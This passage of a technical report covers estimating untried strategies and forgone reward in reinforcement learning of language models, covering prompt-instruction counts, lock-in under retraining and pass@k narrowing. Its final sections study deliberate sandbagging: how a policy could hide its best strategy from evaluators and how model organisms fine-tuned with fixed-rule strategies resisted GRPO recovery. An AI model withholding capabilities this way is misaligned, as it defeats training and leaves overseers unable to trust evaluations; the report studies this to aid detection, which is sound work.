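The results also depend on the request. Li's team asked for variety and encouraged the models to include less familiar theorems. When they removed this encouragement or asked for 10 names instead of 20, the models generally named fewer distinct theorems, and the estimated totals fell too. The totals were higher when the team let the models draw from unlikely tokens. The estimates change in these ways because KnowSum estimates what a model would eventually name under one prompt and one way of sampling, not everything the model knows. A theorem that the model would recall only when asked directly about topology might never appear in a general list.

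Theorem names are also unusually easy to count. Each name can be checked against reference works, and the databases that Li's team used held 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name, which puts an upper limit on the total, whereas Shakespeare's vocabulary has no such limit. Li lists recognising singletons among mathematical techniques or pieces of code as an open problem, and an evaluator faces the same problem when sorting rollouts into strategies. A model that can name a theorem may also be unable to use it, so even a correct total would not measure reward.

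### Prompt instructions as species

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, studied how well one language model can explain a concept to another. They needed the best prompt for each task and an estimate of how far their own prompt fell short of it. Their method, ε-estimation, treats short instructions, which they call *units*, as species. For a task about concise writing, one unit might be an instruction to avoid filler words.

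The method has five steps:

1. **Collect units.** One sampler retrieves advice about prompts from the web, another asks a language model for suggestions, and a third extracts the changes that GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, made during its own search.
2. **Measure each unit.** The program adds the unit to a starting prompt and records the change in score on 100 examples.
3. **Build a prompt.** The program adds the helpful units in order of their measured gains, with the largest first, and keeps the stage with the best score. It then removes units that contribute nothing and tries again with some that it had skipped. A final check on separate examples decides whether to use the new prompt or keep the starting one.
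4. **Estimate the number of units.** Chao's bound gives the number that the samplers have not yet produced.
5. **Estimate the missing value.** A curve describes how the score changes with the number of units in the prompt. The program extends it from the units already found to the estimated total.

If S is the number of units found, N is the estimated total and V(k) is the score with k units, then

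missing value = V(N) − V(S),

where V(N) comes from the extended curve. This is closer to forgone reward than to missing reward mass. It does not depend on how often the samplers would produce the missing units, only on how much those units would improve the prompt if someone found them.

The searches worked well. Spangher and colleagues compared their prompts with GEPA's on six benchmarks, using the model Qwen3-8B. They gave GEPA at least as many scored attempts as their own searches wherever the records allow a comparison.

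| Benchmark | GEPA | ε-estimation | Difference, with 95% interval | Units in final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.567 | 0.643 | 0.077 (0.045 to 0.109) | 28 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 0.497 | 0.567 | 0.071 (0.043 to 0.099) | 41 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 0.638 | 0.685 | 0.047 (0.018 to 0.076) | 1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.035 (0.011 to 0.061) | 1 |
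| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 0.417 | 0.442 | 0.025 (−0.003 to 0.053) | 23 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0.016 (−0.010 to 0.043) | 0 |

The largest relative gain, on HoVer, is 14%. Two more searches with the same HoVer units gave smaller gains, of about 0.036, so the table's figure is at the upper end of what the method achieves there. On LiveBench, the final check rejected every unit, and the row compares two of GEPA's own prompts. These results show that the method finds good prompts, but they do not test its estimate of what is still missing, which depends on the last two steps.

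### How many instructions are missing

Spangher and colleagues estimated the total by running the language-model sampler three times on each of five benchmarks, collecting 60 units per run. They treated two units as the same species if enough of their words overlapped. With a strict threshold, almost every unit was a singleton, and the supply of new instructions seemed endless. A looser threshold gave finite estimates from the same units, ranging from 177 for AIME to 550 for IFBench.

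Even with the looser threshold, the totals are very uncertain. The 60 suggestions in one run are not independent, because the model produces them together and tends to explore related ideas. For HotpotQA, the estimate from all three runs was 337 units. Leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498, and resampling whole runs gave a lower limit of 23.

The choice of sampler matters just as much. When Spangher and colleagues used a stronger language model to suggest instructions, the estimated total for the same benchmark rose from 337 to 1,061. Chao's formula is meant to give a lower bound, so the two figures are consistent, but the lower one did not indicate how many more instructions a better sampler would propose.

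### Extending the value curve

The value curve is the part of the method with no equivalent in the earlier ecological work. Spangher and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to the scores, a power law and an exponential:

V(k) = a − b/kᶜ or V(k) = a − b × rᵏ,

where r is between 0 and 1. Both level off at a as the number of units grows, so a is the estimated score of the ideal prompt.

They tested the curves by fitting them to the first few points and predicting the rest. For the power law, the median error across the six benchmarks was 0.018 when predicting one to three units ahead, 0.020 for four to eight, and 0.029 for nine or more. The exponential did about as well at short range, but its error rose to 0.043 for nine or more units. The worst errors came from curves fitted to only five points on LiveBench. They reached 0.43 for the power law and 2.1 for the exponential, although a score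 cannot exceed 1.

Many of the missing values are no larger than the typical error of 0.02. For example, the power law put the missing value at 0.018 for HotpotQA, 0.001 for IFBench and −0.002 for PUPA. The longest estimates also go much further than the tests. The HotpotQA curve contains 68 units, but the estimated total is 337. Spangher and colleagues accept that their tests give no guarantee for predictions 50 units ahead or for the final level.

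These tests have a more basic problem as support for an estimate of unseen value. The program ranks all the known units by measured gain before it builds the curve, so the largest gains tend to come first and the curve flattens as the units become less useful. Hiding the later part of the curve therefore only tests predictions about known, lower-ranked units. An undiscovered unit could fall anywhere in the ranking, even first. A more relevant test would hide a random set of units before the ranking, estimate their value from the remaining units, and compare that estimate with what the hidden units add.

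Spangher and colleagues came close to this when they repeated the search without the units from GEPA. The score fell by 0.013 on HotpotQA, within the margin of error, and by 0.037 on HoVer, outside it. But repeating the HoVer search with all the units also lowered the score by more than 0.03, so some of the loss may be due to chance. They did not compare either loss with a forecast.

In their appendix, Spangher and colleagues also measured how often later scores exceeded the estimated ceiling. An upper limit should rarely be too low, so being right on average is not enough. Later scores exceeded the simple power-law ceiling 27% of the time, compared with a target of 5%, and more than half the time on HoVer and LiveBench. They therefore required the curve to rise with k and the ceiling to be no lower than the best score already observed. When they also excluded fits to fewer than eight points,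 scores up to eight units ahead exceeded the ceiling 2.4% of the time.

| Benchmark | Units in curve | Score after last unit | Best score in curve | Original ceiling | Corrected ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68 | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.611 | 0.644 |
| IFBench | 48 | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.892 |
| HoVer | 32 | 0.560 | 0.660 | 0.592 | 0.660 |
| LiveBench | 32 | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
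| AIME | 48 | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.480 | 0.633 |
| PUPA | 23 | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.889 | 0.952 |

These scores come from the examples used to build the prompts and are not comparable with the earlier benchmark results. On five of the six benchmarks, the original ceiling was lower than a score the search had already reached. The correction raises the ceiling to exactly that score. Spangher and colleagues point out that the estimated value of all the unseen units is therefore zero on those benchmarks. The curve predicts an improvement over the best known prompt only on LiveBench, where it is 0.010.

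The corrected ceiling passes most of the tests because the program adds the best units first, so later additions rarely set a new record. Passing these tests does not rule out that a newly discovered unit would set one.

### Are rare instructions worth less?

Spangher and colleagues list five assumptions behind the missing value. Two are that the samplers cover the units of interest and that the order in which units arrive does not matter. The stronger sampler and the repeated runs cast doubt on both. A third is that the value curve levels off. Both kinds of fitted curve level off by design, so a good fit is only weak evidence for this assumption.

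Another assumption is that a set of units never improves the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. The method works best when this holds, and the evidence for it is fairly good on the benchmarks. In the sequences the program tried, the sum of the separate gains was always larger than the combined gain, usually several times larger. Spangher and colleagues also tested 120 random pairs of HoVer units that had not helped separately, and no pair produced a clear improvement. But they did not test groups of three on that benchmark or pairs on the others. In a different part of their work, the units were criteria in a marking scheme, and these were worth more together than separately.

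Estimates of missing value depend most on the assumption that a unit's chance of discovery is related to its worth. Chao's bound estimates how many rare units remain undiscovered, but not how useful they are. Extending the flat end of the value curve treats them as nearly worthless, which would be reasonable if samplers found the best instructions first and less and less useful ones later.

The data suggest the opposite. On four of the five benchmarks with repeated runs, units found only once were worth more on average than units found at least three times. The average gains were 0.027 and 0.004 for HotpotQA, and 0.044 and 0.033 for AIME. Spangher and colleagues do not give margins of error for these averages, so the AIME difference may be due to chance. Units found once may be worth more because a model often suggests things it already does, such as reading the question carefully, and adding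 these to the prompt changes little, while an unusual suggestion is more likely to change its behaviour.

Whatever the reason, the rare instructions tended to be better even though the samplers were not deliberately hiding good ones. An evaluator who assumes that a policy's rare strategies are worth less than its common ones could therefore be wrong even if the policy is honest.

Spangher and colleagues tried to correct for unseen units by valuing each at the average gain of the singletons, but obtained impossible totals. At 0.027 each, 38 missing units would add more than 1, the maximum possible score, and HotpotQA may have hundreds of them. The separate gains overlap, and the data do not show how much the gains from unseen units would overlap with each other or with those from known ones. The reward-weighted estimator introduced earlier also uses singletons, but it estimates what new strategies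 contribute at their present probabilities, whereas the missing value depends on the combined effect of putting all the missing units into one prompt.

### One rare instruction

Even a reliable average would not account for a single exceptional unit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sampler proposes a certain instruction once in 10,000 draws, and that this instruction would raise the HotpotQA score by 0.20. The 180 draws used for the species estimate would have a 98% chance of missing it. If they did, the singleton and doubleton counts, the estimated total and the value curve would all be the same as if the instruction did not exist. The original estimate of the missing value would still be 0.018, less than a tenth of the true figure, and the corrected ceiling would allow no improvement over the best known prompt. The sampler would need about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of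 finding the instruction.

Sampling more of the common units would not solve this problem, because their values do not limit the value of the rare one. The method needs an assumption about the *tail* of the distribution of values, meaning how quickly very large gains become less likely. Insurers face a similar problem when they estimate how bad a future flood could be, so they fit a curve to the largest flood losses on record and extend it beyond the worst one.

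Spangher and colleagues tried to do this with a Pareto model, a standard choice for rare large values. On every benchmark, the fitted maximum was exactly the largest value already in the sample, and they abandoned the attempt. It is much more likely that the fit had failed than that the search had already found the best possible value on every benchmark. Some models of this family can fit a sample arbitrarily well by placing the maximum at its largest observation, so the fitted maximum may contain no information about values beyond the sample. A better fitting procedure might avoid this failure, but it would still have to assume that the undiscovered gains follow the same pattern as the known ones.

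For many benchmarks, a very high-scoring prompt certainly exists. If each question has a fixed correct answer, someone could write all the answers into the prompt, and a model that copied them would score close to 1. Spangher and colleagues mention this limit when explaining why they do not try to estimate the best score over all possible prompts. None of their samplers is likely to produce such an answer key, and a user would not want one that did. But because such a prompt exists, a search can appear complete while much higher scores remain possible.

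Their estimate therefore covers only what their chosen samplers would find if sampling continued in the same way. A different source of suggestions could raise the score even if the estimated missing value were zero, so they call every ceiling relative to its declared samplers. In practice, the units came from a narrower range of sources than the three the method describes. The web sampler contributed no units to any of the five benchmark collections for which they give a breakdown by source, and on HotpotQA, 60 of the 68 units came from asking a language model for suggestions. The method also breaks prompts into separate instructions, so it cannot assess changes that affect the whole prompt, such as a different tone or persona.

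## A model retrained on its own outputs

Spangher and colleagues counted instructions using fixed samplers, but reinforcement learning changes the policy after every round of rollouts. This feedback can make a good strategy too rare to find, even if the model isn't trying to hide it.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model the process as a loop that repeats four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model draws N outputs independently from its current distribution.
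2. **Verify.** A checker accepts or rejects each output.
3. **Accumulate.** The accepted outputs join an archive of everything accepted so far.
4. **Retrain.** The archive changes the distribution that the model will draw from in the next round.

The intended systems search for proofs or molecules, and each valid output is a discovery. For a policy, the discoveries are rewarded strategies, and the grader determines which outputs are valid.

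### New to the batch or new to the archive

After any round, there are two kinds of missing mass. The *batch unseen mass* is the ordinary missing mass of the latest batch, which Good–Turing estimates. The *undiscovered valid mass* is the chance that a draw produces a valid output that the checker has not accepted in any round. Progress depends on the undiscovered valid mass, which Good–Turing does not estimate.

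Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 100 singletons. Of these, 60 are invalid, 38 are already in the archive from earlier rounds, and two are valid and new, the only discoveries in the batch. The Good–Turing estimate is 10%, but only 0.2% of the draws were discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest using the fraction of discoveries directly, since it is an unbiased estimate of the undiscovered valid mass at the start of the round. This estimate requires a complete archive and a reliable checker. It also describes only the current model, so it doesn't account for valid outputs that the model has almost stopped producing.

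### How early successes take over

In the main version of NOVA, retraining picks the distribution Q that maximises

η × (average score under Q) − D(Q, Qₜ) − λ × D(Q, B).

Here Qₜ is the current distribution, B is a fixed base distribution such as the original pretrained model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each output x has a score sₜ(x), which in the simplest case is 1 if x is in the archive and 0 if not. The number η sets the strength of reinforcement, and λ sets the strength of the *anchor* that ties the policy to B. The solution is

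Qₜ₊₁(x) ∝ Qₜ(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × e^(γsₜ(x)), with ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ).

Without an anchor (λ = 0), the rule multiplies each probability by e^(ηsₜ(x)) and rescales. The log-odds of one output against another therefore grow every round by η times the difference in their scores. If an early success scores 1 higher than another output and η is 0.5, its odds against that output grow by a factor of 1.65 per round.

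With an anchor, the rule first moves the log-odds part of the way back to their value under B, then adds the new advantage. For λ = 0.5, each round removes a third of the accumulated distortion and adds a third of a unit. These balance when the distortion reaches η/λ = 1, a factor of e (about 2.7) in the odds.

| Rounds | Growth in odds, no anchor | Growth in odds, anchor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
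| 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 2.7 |

The figures are new calculations from the update rule, for a policy that starts at B. The long-run factor depends on the strength of the anchor relative to the reinforcement. With λ = 0.05, the factor is again about 22,000, although the policy takes longer to reach it.

### Lock-in and anchoring

The lock-in theorem covers training without an anchor. It assumes that an accepted output i and an undiscovered valid output k both have positive probability, and that i's score exceeds k's by at least some Δ > 0 in every round until k is discovered. The ratio of k's probability to i's then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηΔt) over t rounds. Because these ratios have a finite sum over all future rounds, there is a positive probability that the model never produces k.

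The anchoring theorem requires λ > 0 and a starting policy that can produce exactly the same outputs as B. It also assumes that scores within a round never differ by more than L, and that the log of the ratio between the starting policy and B varies by at most C₀. Then, for every such output and in every round,

e^(−C) × B(x) ≤ Qₜ(x) ≤ e^C × B(x), where C is the larger of C₀ and ηL/λ.

The loop eventually finds every valid output if four further conditions hold:

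- there are finitely many valid outputs, and B gives each a positive probability;
- the archive keeps everything valid;
- the checker never accepts an invalid output;
- the checker accepts each undiscovered valid output with at least some fixed probability whenever it appears.

A rare strategy can still take a very long time to appear. If C = 1 and B gives a strategy a probability of one in a million, the average wait could be 2.7 million draws. The anchor also can't help with a strategy that B never produces.

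Still, an evaluator needs a lower limit of this kind to bound forgone reward. Suppose B were known to use every available strategy at least 1% of the time. With C = 1, the policy would use each at least 0.37% of the time, so a missing reward mass of 0.002 would cap the reward of any unseen strategy at 0.54. This application is new and does not appear in *NOVA*. It requires knowing how often B uses strategies that nobody has seen, which is rarely possible.

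Avestimehr and colleagues describe the model as stylised. It changes probabilities directly, whereas training changes a network's weights. Learning about one problem can therefore affect many others. A score that also rewards strategies related to past successes might help an undiscovered strategy instead of suppressing it.

### How narrowing produces an estimate of zero

In an invented example of how lock-in affects the frequency counts, three strategies share 99% of a policy's probability equally, and ten others have 0.1% each. The archive already contains the three common ones. Before training, a sample of 1,000 rollouts would contain about 3.7 singletons on average, so the Good–Turing estimate would average about 0.37%, which matches the expected missing mass.

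Now suppose training has no anchor, η = 0.5, and eight rollouts per round. By the arithmetic behind the lock-in theorem, there is an 81% chance that none of the ten rare strategies ever appears. If none has appeared after 20 rounds, their total probability is about one in two million. A new sample of 1,000 rollouts would almost certainly contain only the three common strategies, each several hundred times. It would then have no singletons, so the estimate would be zero.

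The estimate is accurate both before and after training. It fell because the ten strategies became rarer, not because the policy had tried them. If one of them would earn the full reward of 1 and the common ones earn 0.4, the forgone reward is still about 0.6. With an anchor of 0.5 to the starting policy, the same sample would contain about 2.6 singletons, and training would eventually find all ten strategies. Adaptive bias in fuzzing has the opposite effect, because a greybox fuzzer's feedback makes new behaviour easier to reach.

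An evaluator who kept the rollouts from before training could notice the change, because that earlier sample would probably contain about six of the ten rare strategies and the later sample would contain none of those.

Retraining can also lock in the checker's mistakes. Suppose half of a model's outputs are invalid and the checker accepts 1% of these, along with every valid output. Mistakes make up half of the new acceptances when 0.5% of outputs are new discoveries, and 91% when discoveries fall to 0.05% of outputs. Retraining then reinforces these mistakes in the same way as real successes.

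### Does training narrow what real models can solve?

Researchers have studied narrowing mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check each answer. They usually compare a base model with its trained version using *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is 92%. To estimate it, they draw N attempts, where N is at least k, count the c successes, and calculate

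pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k).

This estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success, and it is right on average. The model may still be able to solve a problem it failed in all 256 attempts, since p, its chance of success on each attempt, could be as high as 1.2%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

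A large k also gives a model more chances to guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level questions that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), however, counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that training helped at every k. Guessing may therefore explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it is a poor explanation for their lead in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

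Easy problems can't settle the question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token but the trained model got right. The base model solved each within 64 attempts, but these problems were easy for it, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

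A model's pass@k can fall even when it has learned to solve some new problems, because it may lose more problems than it gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked 976 held-out problems. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model solved 38 of the remaining 265 but failed on 152 of the 711.

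Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's success rate has not changed and the two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to fall in either set, so a single success is weak evidence of a gain. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. Three of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it. The evidence for losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for gains.

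Much of the loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two of the harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues explain that a problem with one success in eight rollouts probably already has a pass@256 close to 1. More training on it can hardly raise that figure but can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it produces most often.

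Training only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The training algorithm penalised these failed attempts, which would have given GRPO no learning signal. Each result comes from a single training run.

Sun and colleagues' model went from never solving certain puzzles to always solving them, which remains a much clearer example of expansion. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the outcome depends on how often the base model already produces complete solutions and how well it performs the individual steps. In experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After modest supervised practice at combining steps, the models sometimes produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought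 large gains.

None of this shows whether an ability is new, because pass@k measures what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats a model's capacity as expanded if it can solve previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts. But if training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the problem goes from almost certainly unsolved to probably solved at k = 256, even though the model could already solve it before training.

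### Solutions the model can finish but no longer starts

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, so it doesn't show when the model loses some of its strategies for a problem it can still solve. Zhou and Li (2026) avoided this limitation in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle. They trained a small model and sampled 320 attempts per puzzle at several stages of training.

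| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened the range of solutions the model found and then narrowed it. The base model rarely wrote answers in the required format, which probably explains much of the early gain. The final model found slightly more solutions than the base model but only a third as many as the model at step 50. Even on 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%.

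Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had lost the ability to carry out the missing solutions. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. In 28 groups, solutions had appeared at step 50 but appeared in none of the 320 attempts at step 275. When given only the first number and operation, the step-275 model completed a valid solution from the group 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The later model could therefore still complete many of these solutions but had almost stopped starting them. Frequency counts from its ordinary rollouts would not reveal this latent capability, and there is no sign that the model was withholding anything.

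### Anchors in practice

Many training algorithms can include an anchor, which is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and found that pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, used a coefficient of 0.035 and saw pass@256 rise from 68.4% to 70.3%, with a small loss in pass@1. That comparison used only one run with the penalty and one without.

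Neither result tests the anchoring theorem closely. If the coefficient corresponds to λ/η and rewards range from 0 to 1, the theorem limits the distortion to a factor of e^(1/coefficient). By this report's calculation, that limit is more than a trillion for a coefficient of 0.035 and e^1000 for 0.001. A policy could abandon a strategy almost completely without exceeding either limit.

Zhou also tested a more selective anchor. The base model attempts each training problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, training on that problem uses GRPO as usual. If it never succeeds, training leaves out the reward and only penalises movement away from the base model. The table gives results on competition mathematics problems, averaged over three training runs for each method.

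| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with selective anchor | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The selective anchor improved pass@256 over GRPO by 4.6 to 4.8 points in every run. GRPO scored only 0.8 points below the base model, about the same as the variation between runs, so these figures are better evidence that the anchor helps than that GRPO causes narrowing. Zhou attributes the benefit to problems that the base model rarely solves, but the supporting counts are hard to reconcile because they show 654 lost problems of this kind and only 201 in total.

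*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that anchoring a policy to its reference model stabilises training but discourages the policy from finding high-reward solutions that the reference model cannot produce. Anchoring can preserve strategies that the base model already uses, but strategies that the base model almost never uses will remain almost as rare.

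## Models that withhold a capability during reinforcement learning

Ordinary training can make a good strategy rare by accident, but a model could also deliberately make it rare to keep training from reinforcing it, and could choose how rare. The model would then be an adversarial sampler, which chooses its distribution to mislead anyone using the sample. No estimator that relies only on such a sampler's own rollouts can put a useful upper limit on forgone reward.

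### Two worlds that look the same

The proof uses a standard type of statistical argument, but its application to forgone reward is new. The policy from the 1,000-rollout example earns 0.30 on average, and its best observed strategy earns 0.40. Suppose it can also carry out a strategy H, which it uses with probability h on each rollout, and there are two possible worlds that differ only in the reward for H. In the first, H earns 0.25, like the other rare strategies, so the forgone reward is 0.10. In the second, H earns 1, so the forgone reward is 0.70.

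An evaluator draws n rollouts and applies some rule that turns them into an upper limit on the forgone reward. The rule may use the frequency counts, the rewards, the full text of every rollout or anything else in the sample. The evaluator wants the limit to be correct with probability at least 1 − d in either world. The proof has three steps:

1. The two worlds produce the same sample unless H appears in it. The chance that H appears in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, which is at most nh.
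2. In the costly world, the limit must be at least 0.70 with probability at least 1 − d, because that is what the confidence level means.
3. In the harmless world, the evaluator sees the same samples with the same probabilities, apart from a difference of at most nh. The limit is therefore at least 0.70 with probability at least 1 − d − nh.

Suppose h is one in a billion, n is 100,000 and the confidence level is 95%. Then nh is 0.0001, so even in the harmless world the limit must be 0.70 or more in at least 94.99% of samples. The evaluator could have given that limit without an estimator, because no reward exceeds 1 and the policy already earns 0.30.

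More rollouts help only if the evaluator knows a minimum value for h. For the limit to fall below 0.70 in 95% of harmless samples, (1 − h)ⁿ must be at most 0.10. If h is one in a billion, this requires about 2.3 billion rollouts, and a policy that predicted that many could make H even rarer.

The proof doesn't depend on why a policy neglects its best strategy, so it also applies to an honest policy that does so unintentionally. But earlier training may give the evaluator some reason to think that an honest policy's best strategy is not among its rarest.

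There are related results about counting species. According to *Estimating the number of classes* (2007), confidence intervals for the size of a partly sampled population must be one-sided, with a lower bound but no upper one. The proof of Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem on relative error, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), guarantees only that, for some distribution, the estimate is off by more than 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, although they did not try to find the largest possible values. The error in the two-world argument is much larger because the reward of a rare strategy can go from 0.25 to 1 without changing the missing mass.

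### The sampler also chooses the counts

An adversarial sampler also controls the frequency counts. In an invented example, two policies each earn an average reward of 0.30 and avoid a strategy worth 1. The first spreads 1,000 rollouts evenly over 20 weak strategies, so each appears about 50 times. There are no singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The second also takes 1,000 rollouts but uses many minor variants of weak strategies, which produces 300 singletons and 50 doubletons. Its estimated missing mass is 0.30, and Chao's bound gives 300²/(2 × 50) = 900 unseen strategies. The first policy seems to have tried everything and the second seems to have left many strategies untried, although both forgo 0.70 in reward.

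The Good–Turing estimator works correctly for both policies. The earlier 95% limit on the missing mass holds for any fixed distribution, including one that a model has chosen in order to mislead, as long as the draws are independent. The evaluator can ensure this by running each rollout separately with fresh random numbers. However, a policy can make its missing mass large or small without changing the forgone reward.

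The limit also applies only to the conditions under which the evaluator took the sample. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, warns that a model could do well on tasks where it detects that it might be in training and continue to underperform on others. Frequency counts from the tasks where it does well would then provide little information about the rest.

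Like the evaluator, reinforcement learning is limited by what the policy samples. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that is just a table of probabilities for a finite set of actions. Under GRPO, traits associated with high reward became more common and those associated with low reward became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common, even if it was correlated with reward.

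### Training models to resist training

Jang and colleagues investigated whether a language model can avoid rewarded behaviour consistently enough to defeat training. They used *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted behaviour to study it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on particular tasks, and called the result a "locked" model. They then applied GRPO with a reward for doing those tasks well, to see whether the model would recover the ability.

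The experiments used three main benchmarks. KernelBench requires fast code for graphics processors that gives the same results as a reference version. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, with an average of 5.6 tests per task. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge.

In the simpler experiments, the locked model underperformed on a task in every context. In the other experiments, it underperformed only when the prompt contained a marker associated with evaluations. It performed well without the marker, which showed that it still had the ability. A flat reward curve alone could not have shown this. For BigCodeBench, Jang and colleagues used separate sets of tasks to train the model to underperform, to try to recover the ability, and to test the result.

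| Task | Source of the underperformance | Effect of recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Instructions in the prompt, without examples | Full recovery within 100 steps |
| KernelBench | Fine-tuning | Performance stayed well below normal for over 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio | Fine-tuning to give any wrong answer | Accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% |
| WMDP-Bio | Fine-tuning to follow a fixed rule | Accuracy stayed near 25% in nearly all runs |
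| BigCodeBench | Instructions in the prompt | Success rate rose from 5–11% to 17–21% in 150 steps and was still rising |
| BigCodeBench, with marker | Brief fine-tuning | Performance rose to two or three times its starting level |
| BigCodeBench, with marker | Longer fine-tuning | Little change |
| WMDP-Bio with a search tool, with marker | Fine-tuning | Accuracy fell |

Instructions alone were mostly too weak, because the model followed them inconsistently and further training soon eroded their effect. Fine-tuning could produce strong resistance, but only if it was thorough. The more thoroughly locked BigCodeBench model passed about 20% of tests when the marker was present, compared with about 65% for the unlocked model. It remained resistant when Jang and colleagues varied the recovery training settings.

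In earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt and others in 2024, reinforcement learning largely recovered models' hidden abilities, according to Jang and colleagues. Those models imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Jang and colleagues' models instead reasoned about how to underperform and followed a deliberate strategy. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, an earlier workshop paper by Jang's group, reported that Qwen3-14B resisted elicitation on WMDP.

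### Why a fixed rule resisted

Two of the locked models answered WMDP-Bio questions without a search tool. Both started near 25% accuracy, which is about chance. One model's strategy was to give any wrong answer, and training recovered much of its ability. The other followed a fixed rule that ignored the content of the question. Its accuracy stayed near chance except in one run with larger groups, where it rose after about 500 steps.

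Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO compares rollouts within a group. A new calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a model has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt at any question, 68% of groups of four contain both right and wrong answers, and training can learn from the contrast. If a model follows a fixed rule perfectly, it gives the same answer to a question all four times. The rule happens to be right on about a quarter of the questions, but the rewards give no signal because every group is either all right or all wrong.

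This may not be the whole explanation, because the model with the fixed rule followed it only about 80% of the time. If its departures were independent, 59% of groups of four would contain at least one departure. The resistance is easier to understand if the departures happened mostly on certain questions, or were no more likely than the rule to give the right answer.

Jang and colleagues also conclude that graded rewards make resistance harder. Two faulty programs often pass different numbers of tests, so their rewards differ even if neither program works. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes small differences matter. Suppose seven of eight programs pass one test in five and the eighth passes two in five. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had passed every test and the others none.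 Training can then reinforce slightly better programs step by step, much as partial credit helped Sun and colleagues' model learn puzzles it had never solved.

The evidence for this conclusion is only suggestive, because it compares different benchmarks rather than two kinds of reward on the same tasks. Even with graded rewards, one locked model on each of the two programming benchmarks did not recover.

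In the experiment with a search tool, recovery training made the locked model more accurate on questions without the marker and less accurate on questions with it. An unlocked model improved on both. Jang and colleagues see this as selective learning, but the reward may have contributed. It gave right answers a weight of 1.0 and use of the search tool a weight of 0.3, and the locked model underperformed by searching badly. By rewarding searches, training may have reinforced the behaviour it was supposed to remove. This interpretation is new, and the published results do not test it.

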